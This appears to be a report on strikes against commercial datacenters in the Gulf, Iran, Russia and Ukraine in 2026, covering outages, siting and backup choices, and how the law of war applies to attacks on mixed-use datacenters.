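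AWS's outage log lists no deaths or injuries, but such a log wouldn't be expected to record them. It is also unclear whether any service failure caused physical harm. SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights organisation, warns that hospitals could lose patient records, give the wrong medicine or miss operations if enough datacenters went down, but it doesn't claim that this happened in the Gulf. The press reported mostly financial and practical harm from service failures, such as trouble with payments and taxi bookings.

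### Would remote sites have helped?

The strikes caused fire, water and structural damage at the sites. A remote location would have lowered the danger to neighbours, though fire engines might have taken longer to arrive. Bahrain has hardly any remote locations, because it covers only about 800 square kilometres. The presence of civilians evidently didn't deter Iran from striking in two small, heavily urbanised countries. This is limited evidence about deterrence, though, since Iran may have expected a few drones to kill hardly anyone.

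The strikes would have disrupted service just as much if the datacenters had been in the desert. The distance that mattered was between a customer's main system and its backup. Amazon's UAE and Bahrain regions are a few hundred kilometres apart, which would normally be ample protection against a fire or flood, but both lost capacity within about a day because both countries were within Iran's reach. A company in Dubai could have carried on if it had a backup in Frankfurt, but would have been in serious trouble if its only backup was in Bahrain.

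Customers need working cables to reach distant backups. According to Kahn, seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, were again threatening that route. It is therefore much safer to copy data to a distant site before a war starts.

AWS's log and the press reports contain no account of harm to the grid. The datacenters suddenly stopped drawing power from it, but the public evidence doesn't show how much they had been using or whether grid operators noticed. Building them away from cities wouldn't have changed how much demand the grid lost.

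Air defences might have reduced all of these harms by stopping the drones. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, suggested that companies expanding in the Middle East might need missile defence for their datacenters. The UAE has since considered underground and blast-resistant construction for a large AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI datacenters to remain unfortified so that rivals can still disable a dangerous project, but that reason does not apply to a cloud region that serves banks. If governments agreed to leave AI training sites undefended, they would need to exempt cloud datacenters like these, which would be hard where the two share a campus.

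### Iran's reasons, and what the military used

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, said it had targeted the Bahrain datacenter because AWS hosted US military work there, according to Tom's Hardware. The Iranian news agency Fars wrote that the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. The IRGC's statement implies that Iran already knew what the datacenter was for, while the one from Fars sounds more like Iran was trying to find out. Both statements concern Bahrain, where the drone missed the building, and neither explains the two direct hits in the UAE, though hitting two datacenters of the same company suggests that Iran was aiming at them.

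The US military uses AWS. Its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a programme for buying computing from commercial providers, relies on the same kind of infrastructure as banks and taxi apps. According to Kahn, several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the strikes on Iran. None of this shows that any of the work ran in Bahrain or the UAE. AWS declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether Iran's strikes interrupted any military computing.

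The most specific evidence comes from Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs Zephr.xyz. He told the defence news site DefenseScoop that government work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, two of the Pentagon's categories for sensitive data, stays in facilities inside the United States. He acknowledged that the damaged sites might have held contractors' data or data not used in operations. Gorman was not speaking for AWS or the Pentagon, but if he is right, Iran disrupted many civilian customers and little of military importance. Whether an attack on such a datacenter is lawful depends heavily on whose data it holds and how that data is used, which outsiders usually can't check.

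Ten days after the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim warned that American companies that had supplied technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. It listed about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, according to SMEX. The IRGC claimed in April to have hit a datacenter in Dubai linked to Oracle. Pure DC, a British datacenter company, paused all its investments in the region after one of its sites in the UAE was damaged.

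In July the IRGC said it had fired at what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports the cruise missile strike as fact but attributes the claim of destruction to Iranian state media. The Bahrain region had been offline since April, so customers would not have seen a new outage that could confirm the claim. A strike might still have ended the chance of recovering their data.

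SMEX wants governments and companies to keep military and civilian work in separate datacenters, so that civilian ones don't become lawful targets. In principle, this would have removed the IRGC's stated reason for attacking in Bahrain. It would do less against the threat that Tasnim published, which was based on what a company had sold to Israel. A Google datacenter with only civilian customers could still be on Tasnim's list because of Google's contracts elsewhere. Separation also works only if the enemy believes it has happened, and Iran had no way to inspect AWS's customer records.

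### The reported strikes in Tehran

American and Israeli forces may have attacked datacenters in the same war. According to SMEX, they struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC. SMEX cites unnamed "civil society reports" and doesn't give dates, name the sites or describe the damage. The evidence is much weaker than for the Gulf strikes, where Amazon confirmed the damage and its customers reported outages.

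Without dates, it is unclear whether the Tehran strikes came before or after the ones on AWS, or whether Iran was retaliating in kind. The Tehran datacenters may have been the intended targets, or they may have been damaged in attacks on something nearby. If one of them handled work for the IRGC, the case for treating it as a military target would be much stronger than for a cloud region used by banks and a taxi app.

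## When the law of war permits an attack on a datacenter

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits what armed forces may attack once fighting has begun. The main rules on targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under these rules, a commander must establish that a datacenter is a military objective, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and look for a less harmful way to attack. Moving a datacenter or giving it military status can change the result of each step.

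### Which states the rules bind

Russia and Ukraine are parties to Protocol I, so the treaty covers their strikes on each other's datacenters. The UAE and Bahrain are parties too, but Iran, Israel and the United States are not. Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf therefore fall under customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding without a treaty. Customary law would also govern a war between China and the United States, because only China has joined the protocol.

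This makes little difference in most respects. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt treat the definition of a military objective, proportionality and precautions as customary rules in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* (Just Security), and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains versions of all three. The main exception is the special protection for nuclear power stations, which the United States does not accept as customary law.

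The law of war binds the aggressor and the victim equally. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may use force at all. A peacetime missile strike to stop a rival's AI project, of the kind envisaged under MAIM, would have to comply with both, because the strike would itself start an armed conflict.

### What makes a datacenter a military objective

Article 52 of the protocol classes every object, including a mixed-use datacenter, as either a military objective, which an enemy may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. A datacenter is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time.

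The simplest ground for attacking a datacenter is how it is used. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on the public cloud and that the American military's Maven Smart System runs on AWS. A datacenter that runs such a system in wartime contributes to military action. Just Security gives the example of a datacenter that does not, because it only stores personnel files for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers.

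The contribution has to come from the building itself, so it isn't enough that its owner sells cloud services to an army somewhere else. The same issue arose in July 2026, when Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied the Russian military with drone components and navigation equipment. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* accepts this as the right kind of argument, because it concerns what particular buildings did, but says common ownership is legally irrelevant. By that reasoning, the sales to Israel that Tasnim cited could not make a company's datacenters lawful targets.

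"Purpose" means intended future use. Just Security would require the future military use to be planned or almost certain. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, take a broader view in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think that military ownership of the computers, or a contract for their military use, can be enough to show what the enemy intends. Exceptionally powerful computers might also qualify, they write, because an army could use them for work such as battlefield simulations. On this reading, a large AI campus might become a target before it had done any military work. But Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that datacenters are targetable, and the attack would still have to offer a definite military advantage.

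A strike on a rival's AI training site under MAIM would probably depend on this broader reading. If the site does no military work and the attacker only fears what a future model could do, the site's contribution to military action is close to speculative.

A datacenter's past military use doesn't make it a lawful target. The Intercept, an American news site, asked whether Amazon's AI campus in Indiana had become equivalent to a bomb factory, since its chips had helped build Claude and American forces had reportedly used Claude against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer and visiting professor at Harvard, replied that the facts at the moment of attack matter. The campus could be a target if it were currently training a model for use in military operations, for example to improve how the model classifies objects. A training campus could therefore gain or lose its protection as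 its training jobs change.

The United States also counts "war-sustaining" objects, which help pay for the enemy's war, as lawful targets, and has applied this view to oil facilities and banks. Most states and experts think the link between revenue and fighting is too remote to justify an attack, according to Hathaway, Khan and Revkin in *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*. A bank's datacenter might be a target under the American view because of the money that passes through it, but the majority view would require the attacker to show a more direct connection to the fighting.

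Article 52 requires an attacker to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian if there is doubt. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that this rule is hard to apply to the cloud because providers move work between buildings according to demand, and outsiders can't see which site is handling which data. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not know. The presumption should protect most datacenters, but an attacker can always claim to have secret intelligence that outsiders can't check.

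### When the same work can run elsewhere

Lawyers disagree about whether backup capacity reduces the military advantage of an attack. Alcala and Nasu think it can remove the advantage. If an army keeps copies of its satellite images in several places, destroying one server may achieve too little for that server to be a military objective. Just Security holds that the attack would still bring a small but definite advantage, which would justify less civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, says that the assessment must ignore backups but does not explain why.

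The treaty refers to the circumstances at the time of the attack, which surely include a working backup, so the UNIDIR position is hard to reconcile with the text. The choice between the other two positions affects the case for dispersal. If Alcala and Nasu are right, spreading military computing over ten sites might make it unlawful to attack any one of them alone. An attacker could reply that it planned to hit all ten and that the strikes together would bring the military advantage.

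### Which civilian harm counts

Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no formula for "excessive". Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably have expected beforehand, even if the outcome was different.

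Harm around the site, such as neighbours killed or homes burned, clearly counts. Harm from losing the datacenter's services counts if it foreseeably leads to death, injury or physical damage, for example because a hospital loses a critical system. By the same reasoning, harm to patients would count if a datacenter's sudden disconnection disturbed the grid and caused a blackout. Inconvenience does not count. Just Security gives the example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts, which would matter legally only if it led to something like severe hunger.

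The law is unsettled on whether the loss of a working system counts when nobody is physically harmed. Hathaway and Revkin want it to count, as well as indirect effects on the economy and essential services, and harm that builds up over many attacks. They call this the best reading of existing law but acknowledge that influential states, above all the United States, disagree. If an attack on a cloud region left a million people without card payments for a month, that loss might count for nothing under a narrow reading and for a great deal under theirs.

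A related dispute is whether an attacker must take account of damage to the civilian part of a mixed-use building. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building is a military objective, so damage to its civilian servers doesn't count, even if the armed forces use only one rack in a hundred. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, thinks the attacker must weigh all of that damage against the military gain.

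Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage. Most of the experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, thought data too intangible to qualify. The ICRC has argued that civilian records shouldn't lose protection just because they are digital rather than on paper. The question matters in practice, since AWS announced in September that it couldn't restore some customers' data in the Gulf. Mint's *Decoded* points out that restoring a service is different from recovering the information it held. If data isn't an object, an attack that destroys the only copy of a patient's records is judged only by the damage to equipment and any later harm to the patient.

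The law of war gives extra protection to objects that are indispensable to civilian survival, such as drinking-water installations, which armed forces may not destroy or disable. Moffet and Travers suggest in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that this ban might cover datacenters that run the software for water supply and desalination. That is plausible where the water would stop without the datacenter, but less so where engineers could run the pumps by hand.

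### What the attacker has to do first

Under Article 57, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. It must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

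For a datacenter, this could mean using a cyberattack to block the army's access, or hitting only the hall with the military servers. Hathaway and colleagues cite bombs that American forces used in Iraq and NATO used in Serbia to disable mixed-use targets temporarily. A temporary power cut would similarly spare a datacenter's stored data, though generators might keep the servers running and the cut might also affect other customers on the same power line.

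Moffet and Travers doubt that a missile or drone can be precise enough to destroy one customer's data without hitting the servers around it. They argue that an attack on a mixed-use datacenter therefore risks being indiscriminate, which would make it unlawful however useful it was. Just Security takes the more conventional view that a building with military work inside is a specific, lawful target, and that the attacker must account for the civilian servers through the rules on proportionality and precautions. This view fits the treaty better, because a strike aimed at one such building is directed at a military objective, even if it may still cause excessive harm.

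### What the defender has to do

Article 58 is the closest the law of war comes to a rule on where to build datacenters. It requires states, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, to move civilians away from such objectives, and to take other precautions to protect civilians. It does not require a company to move a purely civilian datacenter out of a city. But a civilian datacenter may become a military objective when an army starts using it, and by then it cannot be moved. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) warns that peacetime decisions about location and protection may determine the risks to civilians in a war.

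Governments can also reduce the danger without moving datacenters. Just Security suggests keeping military work out of shared datacenters, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence datacenter. A military that needs a commercial provider could use separate equipment, such as the self-contained modules Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If that isn't possible, it could at least avoid sites that hold health or banking data.

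Moffet and Travers compare a shared datacenter to a munitions factory in a residential area and think that states have a duty to physically separate military work from civilian work. UNIDIR treats whether the law requires this as an open question. The answer depends on the word "feasible", which allows for military needs. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power it couldn't get from state datacenters alone. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), by four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, says that many technology companies may currently be unable to separate military customers from civilian ones. Their software can keep the data apart, but the work still runs on the same machines, so a missile would destroy both the military and the civilian work.

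If the defender neglects these duties, the attacker still has to take the civilians into account. A government that deliberately kept a military datacenter among apartment blocks would be breaking the law, but the residents would keep their protection as civilians.

### A datacenter beside a nuclear power station

Article 56 forbids an attack on a nuclear power station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack might release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The ban also covers other military objectives at or near the station. A datacenter there would lose this protection only if it gave regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it were the only feasible way to end that support.

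Between parties to the treaty, a mixed-use datacenter beside a reactor could therefore have more legal protection than the same datacenter in a desert. But parties must try to avoid putting military objectives near nuclear stations, and an attacker who ignored the ban could cause far more harm there. In a war involving the United States, Article 56 would not apply as treaty law. The attacker would still have to take particular care and take into account the likely victims of a radiation leak.

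### One campus in three versions

In this example, the army of a country at war uses an AI campus to find targets in drone footage. In the mixed-use versions, the same building also runs hospital records, card payments and a taxi app. In the military-only version, those services run elsewhere. The numbers below are invented counts of the civilian deaths the attacker expects.

| | Mixed-use, in a city | Mixed-use, remote | Military-only, remote |
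|---|---|---|---|
| Military objective? | Yes, if losing the army's work gives the attacker a definite advantage | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Deaths among civilian staff | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths among neighbours | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths among hospital patients | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total deaths that count | 110 | 30 | 10 |
| Damage to civilian servers | Counts for the ICRC, not for the US or Israel | Counts for the ICRC, not for the US or Israel | None |
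| Lost civilian data | Disputed | Disputed | None |
| Failed payments and taxi bookings | Don't count unless they lead to physical harm | Don't count unless they lead to physical harm | None |
| Has the defender taken precautions? | Poorly, unless moving or separating the work was infeasible | Good location, but civilian and military work still share a building | Yes, in both respects |

If an attack would interrupt the army's analysis for two days, a commander might well conclude that 110 deaths would be excessive but 10 would not. Reasonable commanders might disagree about the remote mixed-use campus. If the attack would instead halt a major offensive, even the city campus might be a lawful target. Moving the campus out of the city saves lives in any given attack, but it also makes the attack easier to justify.

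The attacker must then look for a less harmful method. If only three people work at night, a night attack would lower the totals to 103, 23 and 3. A cyberattack on the army's account might kill nobody. If it were feasible and gave the same advantage, the attacker would have to choose it over a missile in all three cases.

In this example, moving the campus prevents 80 deaths per attack, and separating military from civilian work prevents 20. A military-only datacenter need not be remote. According to The Intercept, Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by datacenters in Des Moines, Iowa, and in Northern Virginia. A military-only campus in the imaginary city would still put the 80 neighbours and 10 staff at risk.

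Putting the army's chips in their own building on the remote mixed-use site would be cheaper than building a separate campus. The army's work would then make only that building a military objective. The halls beside it would remain civilian, and even the United States and Israel would have to count damage to them as civilian harm. The separation would protect those halls less if all the buildings shared one cooling plant or substation, because the army's use could make that a military objective too.

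### What military status changes

Classing a datacenter as a military facility doesn't by itself make it a military objective. But that status usually comes with military ownership, soldiers or a location on a base, and these have legal consequences.

Alcala and Nasu write that a datacenter's location is unlikely to make its buildings military objectives unless the place already has military significance, as a base does. They also treat military ownership of the computers as a possible sign of future military use. Being on a base or having military-owned computers makes it easier for an attacker to overcome the presumption that a datacenter is civilian. Soldiers guarding a site and an air-defence battery beside it are themselves lawful targets, so missile defences that protect a cloud region from drones could also draw fire towards it.

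Classing a datacenter as a military facility changes little if it does only military work, because that work already makes it a target. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that this is true of a datacenter supporting the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, even if a private company owns it. Military status is most harmful for a site that mainly serves civilians, because it strengthens the enemy's case for an attack while just as many people still depend on the site's services.

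Hickey and colleagues recommend that companies tell possible attackers that a site is civilian and who would be harmed by its loss, since an attacker must take foreseeable harm into account. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organisations. Its developers announced a prototype in July 2026. The emblem might help an attacker recognise a hospital's servers, but it would not settle the legal status of a building that also holds an army's servers.

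### The people who work there

Engineers at a military datacenter are generally civilians, whoever owns the building. An enemy may attack the building if it is a military objective, but must count the engineers' expected deaths as civilian harm and may not attack them at home. They are still in danger, though. The strikes on the Wildberries warehouses killed eight employees, Just Security reported.

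Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's three conditions, the act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or protected people and objects, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side at the other's expense. Someone who repairs a cooling pump is probably too far removed from the fighting to meet these conditions. Hickey and colleagues warn that an enemy might make a stronger case that someone who refines an AI model that picks military targets is taking a direct part.

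UNIDIR expects that armies may send more civilian technicians to the front to maintain such systems. That would expose the technicians to attacks on the troops and equipment around them, whether or not they met the ICRC's conditions.

### Should datacenters be off limits?

SMEX holds that datacenters should not be lawful targets and thinks that destroying one now probably does far more civilian damage than military benefit would justify. But its call to separate military and civilian work implies that datacenters can become lawful targets under present law.

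Buzatu sees difficulties with a complete ban on attacks. Commercial datacenters can have real military value, which a complete ban would ignore whenever civilians used the same site. It would also give armies a reason to move their computing into civilian buildings. Buzatu is equally critical of treating a whole datacenter as military as soon as it does anything useful for an army, because this undermines the presumption of civilian status. A ban limited to datacenters that do no military work would avoid the difficulties of a complete ban, but the law already protects those datacenters. It doesn't give an enemy a way to verify that a datacenter does no military work.

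### How lawyers have judged the strikes of 2026

No public evidence shows that the Amazon datacenters in the Gulf did military work, and American rules require contractors to get special permission to store government data abroad outside Defense Department premises. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful unless the datacenters had a military use or were almost certain to have one. If they had one, too little is known about the expected harm and gain to say whether the strikes were lawful.

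Moffet and Travers are more confident and call the attacks likely war crimes. They rely heavily on the lack of public evidence for Iran's claim that the sites supported enemy operations. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the legal question is what Iran knew, and Iran may have had information it didn't publish. Iran's stated wish "to identify the role" of the datacenters is more damaging to its case, because an attacker has to identify that role before it fires. It isn't certain that the datacenter in Bahrain was the target, since the drone landed nearby.

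Moffet and Travers describe the American and Israeli strikes on datacenters in Tehran as a response. They date the strikes to 5 March, which would place them after Iran's first attacks in the Gulf. They don't think there is enough information to judge the strikes. Even if one of the sites did work for the Revolutionary Guards, the attackers would have had to consider any civilians who depended on it.

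Ukraine struck datacenters of the Russian technology company Yandex in October. Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*, an English version of a Politico article, reports that Ukraine aimed to disrupt military planning and communications. If the datacenters did that work, they were probably military objectives. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, said that storing military intelligence or running military AI tools could be grounds for treating a datacenter as a military objective, but he did not accept that running trolls or bots to interfere in foreign elections would be enough. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the British defence institute RUSI, thinks the attacks probably broke the law.

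Ukraine also struck a datacenter that was still under construction for Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, according to Mint. An unfinished building has no current use, so the legal case for attacking it would have to rest on its purpose, meaning its intended future use, or on the American theory of war-sustaining objects. But attacking it would not deprive civilians of any services, because it does not yet provide them.

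Ukraine describes its strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian datacenters and telecommunications sites. That may explain them politically, but it isn't a legal defence. Article 52 binds both countries and forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so whatever Russia did, Ukraine needs to show that each datacenter it struck was a military objective.

DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto University and the University of Oxford, lists glucose monitors among the services affected by the Yandex outages, along with taxi apps and digital wallets. The glucose monitors may matter most for proportionality. A failed taxi booking does not count as civilian harm, but injury to a diabetic whose monitor stops working does if Ukraine could have foreseen it. Few military planners, however, would know that a blood-sugar reading depended on a datacenter in Kaluga.

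## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on datacenters, autumn 2026

Six months after Iran's strikes in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine began attacking each other's commercial datacenters. On 23 September 2026, a Russian attack damaged a Kyiv datacenter that held network equipment for the provider UTELS, and about 100,000 households lost internet access, according to Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Two days later, a drone hit the central Kyiv offices of Datagroup, one of Ukraine's largest telecommunications companies, and killed four people, according to 444's *Internetszolgáltatók és adatközpontok elleni támadásokkal próbálják megbénítani Ukrajna digitális gazdaságát az oroszok* (2026). Russia said Ukrainian military intelligence used the site, Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports.

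Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on five Russian sites. The details below come mostly from *Цели обработки данных* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

| Date | Place | Owner | Power | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | 12 MW | Completely out of operation |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | 63 MW | Partly out of operation |
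| Night of 10–11 October | Vladimir region | Yandex | 40 MW | Completely stopped |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | 82 MW planned | Undisclosed; the site was still under construction |
| Night of 17–18 October | Leningrad region, around St Petersburg | VK | Undisclosed | Transformers and a warehouse damaged, according to the regional governor |

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine and has taxi, delivery, payment and cloud businesses. VK owns VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. UA.News' *Rosja planuje umieścić centra danych pod ziemią z powodu ataków ukraińskich dronów* also lists the Federal Tax Service among the October targets, but it isn't one of the five Kommersant counted.

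Ukrainian government datacenters were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British research group. A pro-war Russian blogger was therefore only partly right to write that both countries had treated datacenters as an informal red line until Russia crossed it in September. The paper also cites an NBC News estimate, which it calls conservative, of 27 attacks on datacenters in total by 17 October 2026, before the strike on VK.

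All of these sites are small by the standards of the American AI industry. The Sasovo site has about a hundredth of the power of Colossus 2, so its sudden disconnection is poor evidence about what would happen to a grid that lost a gigawatt campus. The strikes are better evidence about site harm and service harm.

### Few reported casualties, nationwide outages

Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026) reports that, according to Yandex, nobody was hurt in Vladimir. Four people died in Kyiv, but warning time and building type may explain as much of the difference as location does. The drone in Kyiv hit offices in a business district, and offices hold far more people than server halls. Two days earlier, another Kyiv datacenter, belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, burned without killing its staff, because they were in a shelter elsewhere.

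The Yandex sites weren't especially remote either. Kaluga and Vladimir are regional capitals with several hundred thousand inhabitants each, though the Kaluga datacenter stands in an industrial park, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* (2026). A photograph in the CEOBS article shows smoke rising at night behind blocks of flats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building away from cities, but Yandex had only built away from Moscow. The low casualties are encouraging, but they don't show how much a truly isolated site would reduce them.

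The evidence of harm to services is much clearer. The outages on 8 October were worst in Moscow and St Petersburg, hundreds of kilometres from the burning building in Sasovo. Kyiv Independent reports that banking services, many shops' websites and the Russian Railways site became unreachable. The later strikes disrupted taxi bookings, food deliveries, card payments and smart-home devices, and customers of the internet provider Dom.ru also had trouble. Some arbitration courts cancelled or postponed hearings, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The paper adds that Yandex dominates digital life in many former Soviet countries, so the outages may well have reached Central Asia, but it describes failures only in Russia.

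The equipment that Russia hit in Kyiv on 23 September connected local homes to the internet, so the damage stayed mostly in and around the city. Yandex's buildings ran services for the whole country, but their combined 115 MW was only about 6 percent of Russia's datacenter capacity, which Kommersant puts at 1.8 GW. The actual loss was smaller, because part of the Kaluga site kept working.

Yandex regularly drilled for the loss of one of its six datacenters by shutting one down and rerouting the traffic. Like Amazon in the Gulf, it hadn't prepared for attacks on several sites in succession. Ukraine then disabled two of the datacenters and damaged a third within four days. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud division declared an emergency, called its remaining capacity unstable and told customers to use their own recovery plans.

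Spare capacity still helped considerably. Yandex began restoring services on the afternoon after the Vladimir strike, starting with the most popular ones, although some parts were still recovering more than a week later. Maksut Shadayev, Russia's digital development minister, credited the company's backups. Yandex later reported that it had lost 2.8 percent of the data in its cloud, according to Klerk.ru's *Минцифры призвало российские дата-центры уходить под землю вместо переезда за границу*. Most Yandex customers fared far better than Amazon customers who had kept everything in the first UAE zone, but any business whose only records were in that 2.8 percent lost them.

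Yandex also arranged for three competitors to take in its customers quickly. One of them was VK, whose own datacenter came under attack a week later. VK said its services stayed available, though outage trackers recorded a surge of complaints. It isn't clear whether that building held any data moved from Yandex. Still, the attack shows how hard it is to find a safe backup inside a country when all of its large providers are potential targets.

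Service failures can also kill people in wartime. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, pointed out that people rely on the internet for warnings of incoming missiles and drones. A household that lost its connection on 23 September might have missed a warning, although people can also hear of attacks through sirens and mobile phones. In Russia, the failed glucose monitors on DIESL's list probably posed the most direct danger.

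### Weaker air defence outside Moscow

Meduza, an independent Russian news site, thinks Yandex and Sberbank built in the wrong places, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. It points out that all three damaged Yandex datacenters were outside the Moscow region, which has Russia's best air defence. Russia doesn't have enough short-range missile systems for the whole country and has massed them around the capital. Videos of the attacks suggest that the Yandex sites had some protection, probably mobile gun crews or automatic turrets, but these couldn't stop a large wave of drones. Meduza therefore thinks companies in and around Moscow have gained a competitive advantage.

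A company that moves its datacenter away from the capital might lose some protection from drones. As a rough example, suppose an attacker sends ten drones at a datacenter, and each has a 10 percent chance of getting through near the capital but a 50 percent chance in a provincial town. On average, one drone would hit the datacenter near the capital and five would hit the provincial one. If the attacker is equally likely to choose either site, moving to the provinces lowers expected deaths only if each hit there kills less than a fifth as many people. A site in open country could easily meet that condition, but one on the edge of Vladimir might not. The move would be worse for users because more of the equipment they depend on would be destroyed.

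Even good air defence wouldn't make the Moscow datacenter safe. If each of the ten drones has a 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and one may be enough to start a serious fire. Meduza acknowledges that Ukraine sometimes breaks through Moscow's defences by massing its drones, and has hit the city's oil refinery that way. Drones shot down over a large city are also more likely to fall on people.

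The choice of targets in October fits Meduza's explanation. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's datacenters are in Moscow and the surrounding region. If Ukraine had picked five datacenters at random, the chance that all five would be outside that area would have been 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But Ukraine may have chosen some of them for their size. Yandex designed the Kaluga site as its largest, and officials had promised that Sberbank's would be the largest in Russia.

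Ukraine also concentrates its air defence around its capital, but Russia hit datacenters in Kyiv anyway. Ukraine was critically short of Patriot missiles at the time, according to 444, and was struggling against new jet-powered drones. Being near a well-defended capital helps protect a datacenter only while the defenders have enough ammunition.

The datacenters were vulnerable partly because of how they were built. The contractor for one of the Vladimir datacenters, built in 2016 and 2017, wanted quick construction, room to expand and low cooling costs, so it used a light metal structure instead of the reinforced concrete of Soviet factories. A drone carrying a few dozen kilograms of explosive can do lasting damage to such a building. Meduza says that Russia generally uses missiles against concrete buildings in Ukraine, and that Ukraine has too few missiles to do the same on a large scale.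 A sturdier building might therefore have protected Yandex better than a different location.

### Data abroad and data at home

*Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia before Russia destroyed its Kyiv datacenter, and that only about one customer in 20 was affected. The Ukrainian government has also stored critical data on servers in allied countries, and more companies began moving data abroad after the September strikes.

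Data stored abroad is of little use to people who can't get online, and the 100,000 households in and around Kyiv needed working local equipment to connect. Ukraine has many internet providers with separate networks, which makes it harder to cut off the whole country. Samuel Bendett, an American expert on Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia would have to strike a hundred different sites continuously to knock Ukraine offline.

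Foreign sites can be attacked too. In the same week as the Kyiv strikes, someone set fire to a ground station in central Poland that serves Ukraine through the Starlink satellite network, and local officials blamed sabotage linked to Moscow. CEOBS describes an attempted arson at a Vilnius datacenter in October, probably also aimed at Starlink equipment. But arson usually does less damage than a salvo of drones, and Russia would take a much greater risk by openly bombing a NATO member.

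Russian companies had less freedom to prepare in this way because Russian law requires them to keep personal data and many other kinds of information inside the country. Yandex has a datacenter in Kazakhstan, but a lawyer quoted in Kommersant's *Дата-центры переводят в защищенный режим* (2026) calls the localisation rules one of the main obstacles to using such sites fully. He also says friendly countries have little datacenter capacity to offer. The rules protect Russian data from foreign governments that might seize or read it, but they also keep every copy within range of Ukrainian drones.

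On 2 November, President Putin relaxed the policy slightly with a decree that allows Russian services to use foreign computing capacity temporarily if a government commission and the FSB, the domestic security service, agree. The decree also orders private datacenter owners to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity. Owners can keep using the reserve but must hand it over within a day if the commission asks, according to Expert's *Защита ЦОДов*.

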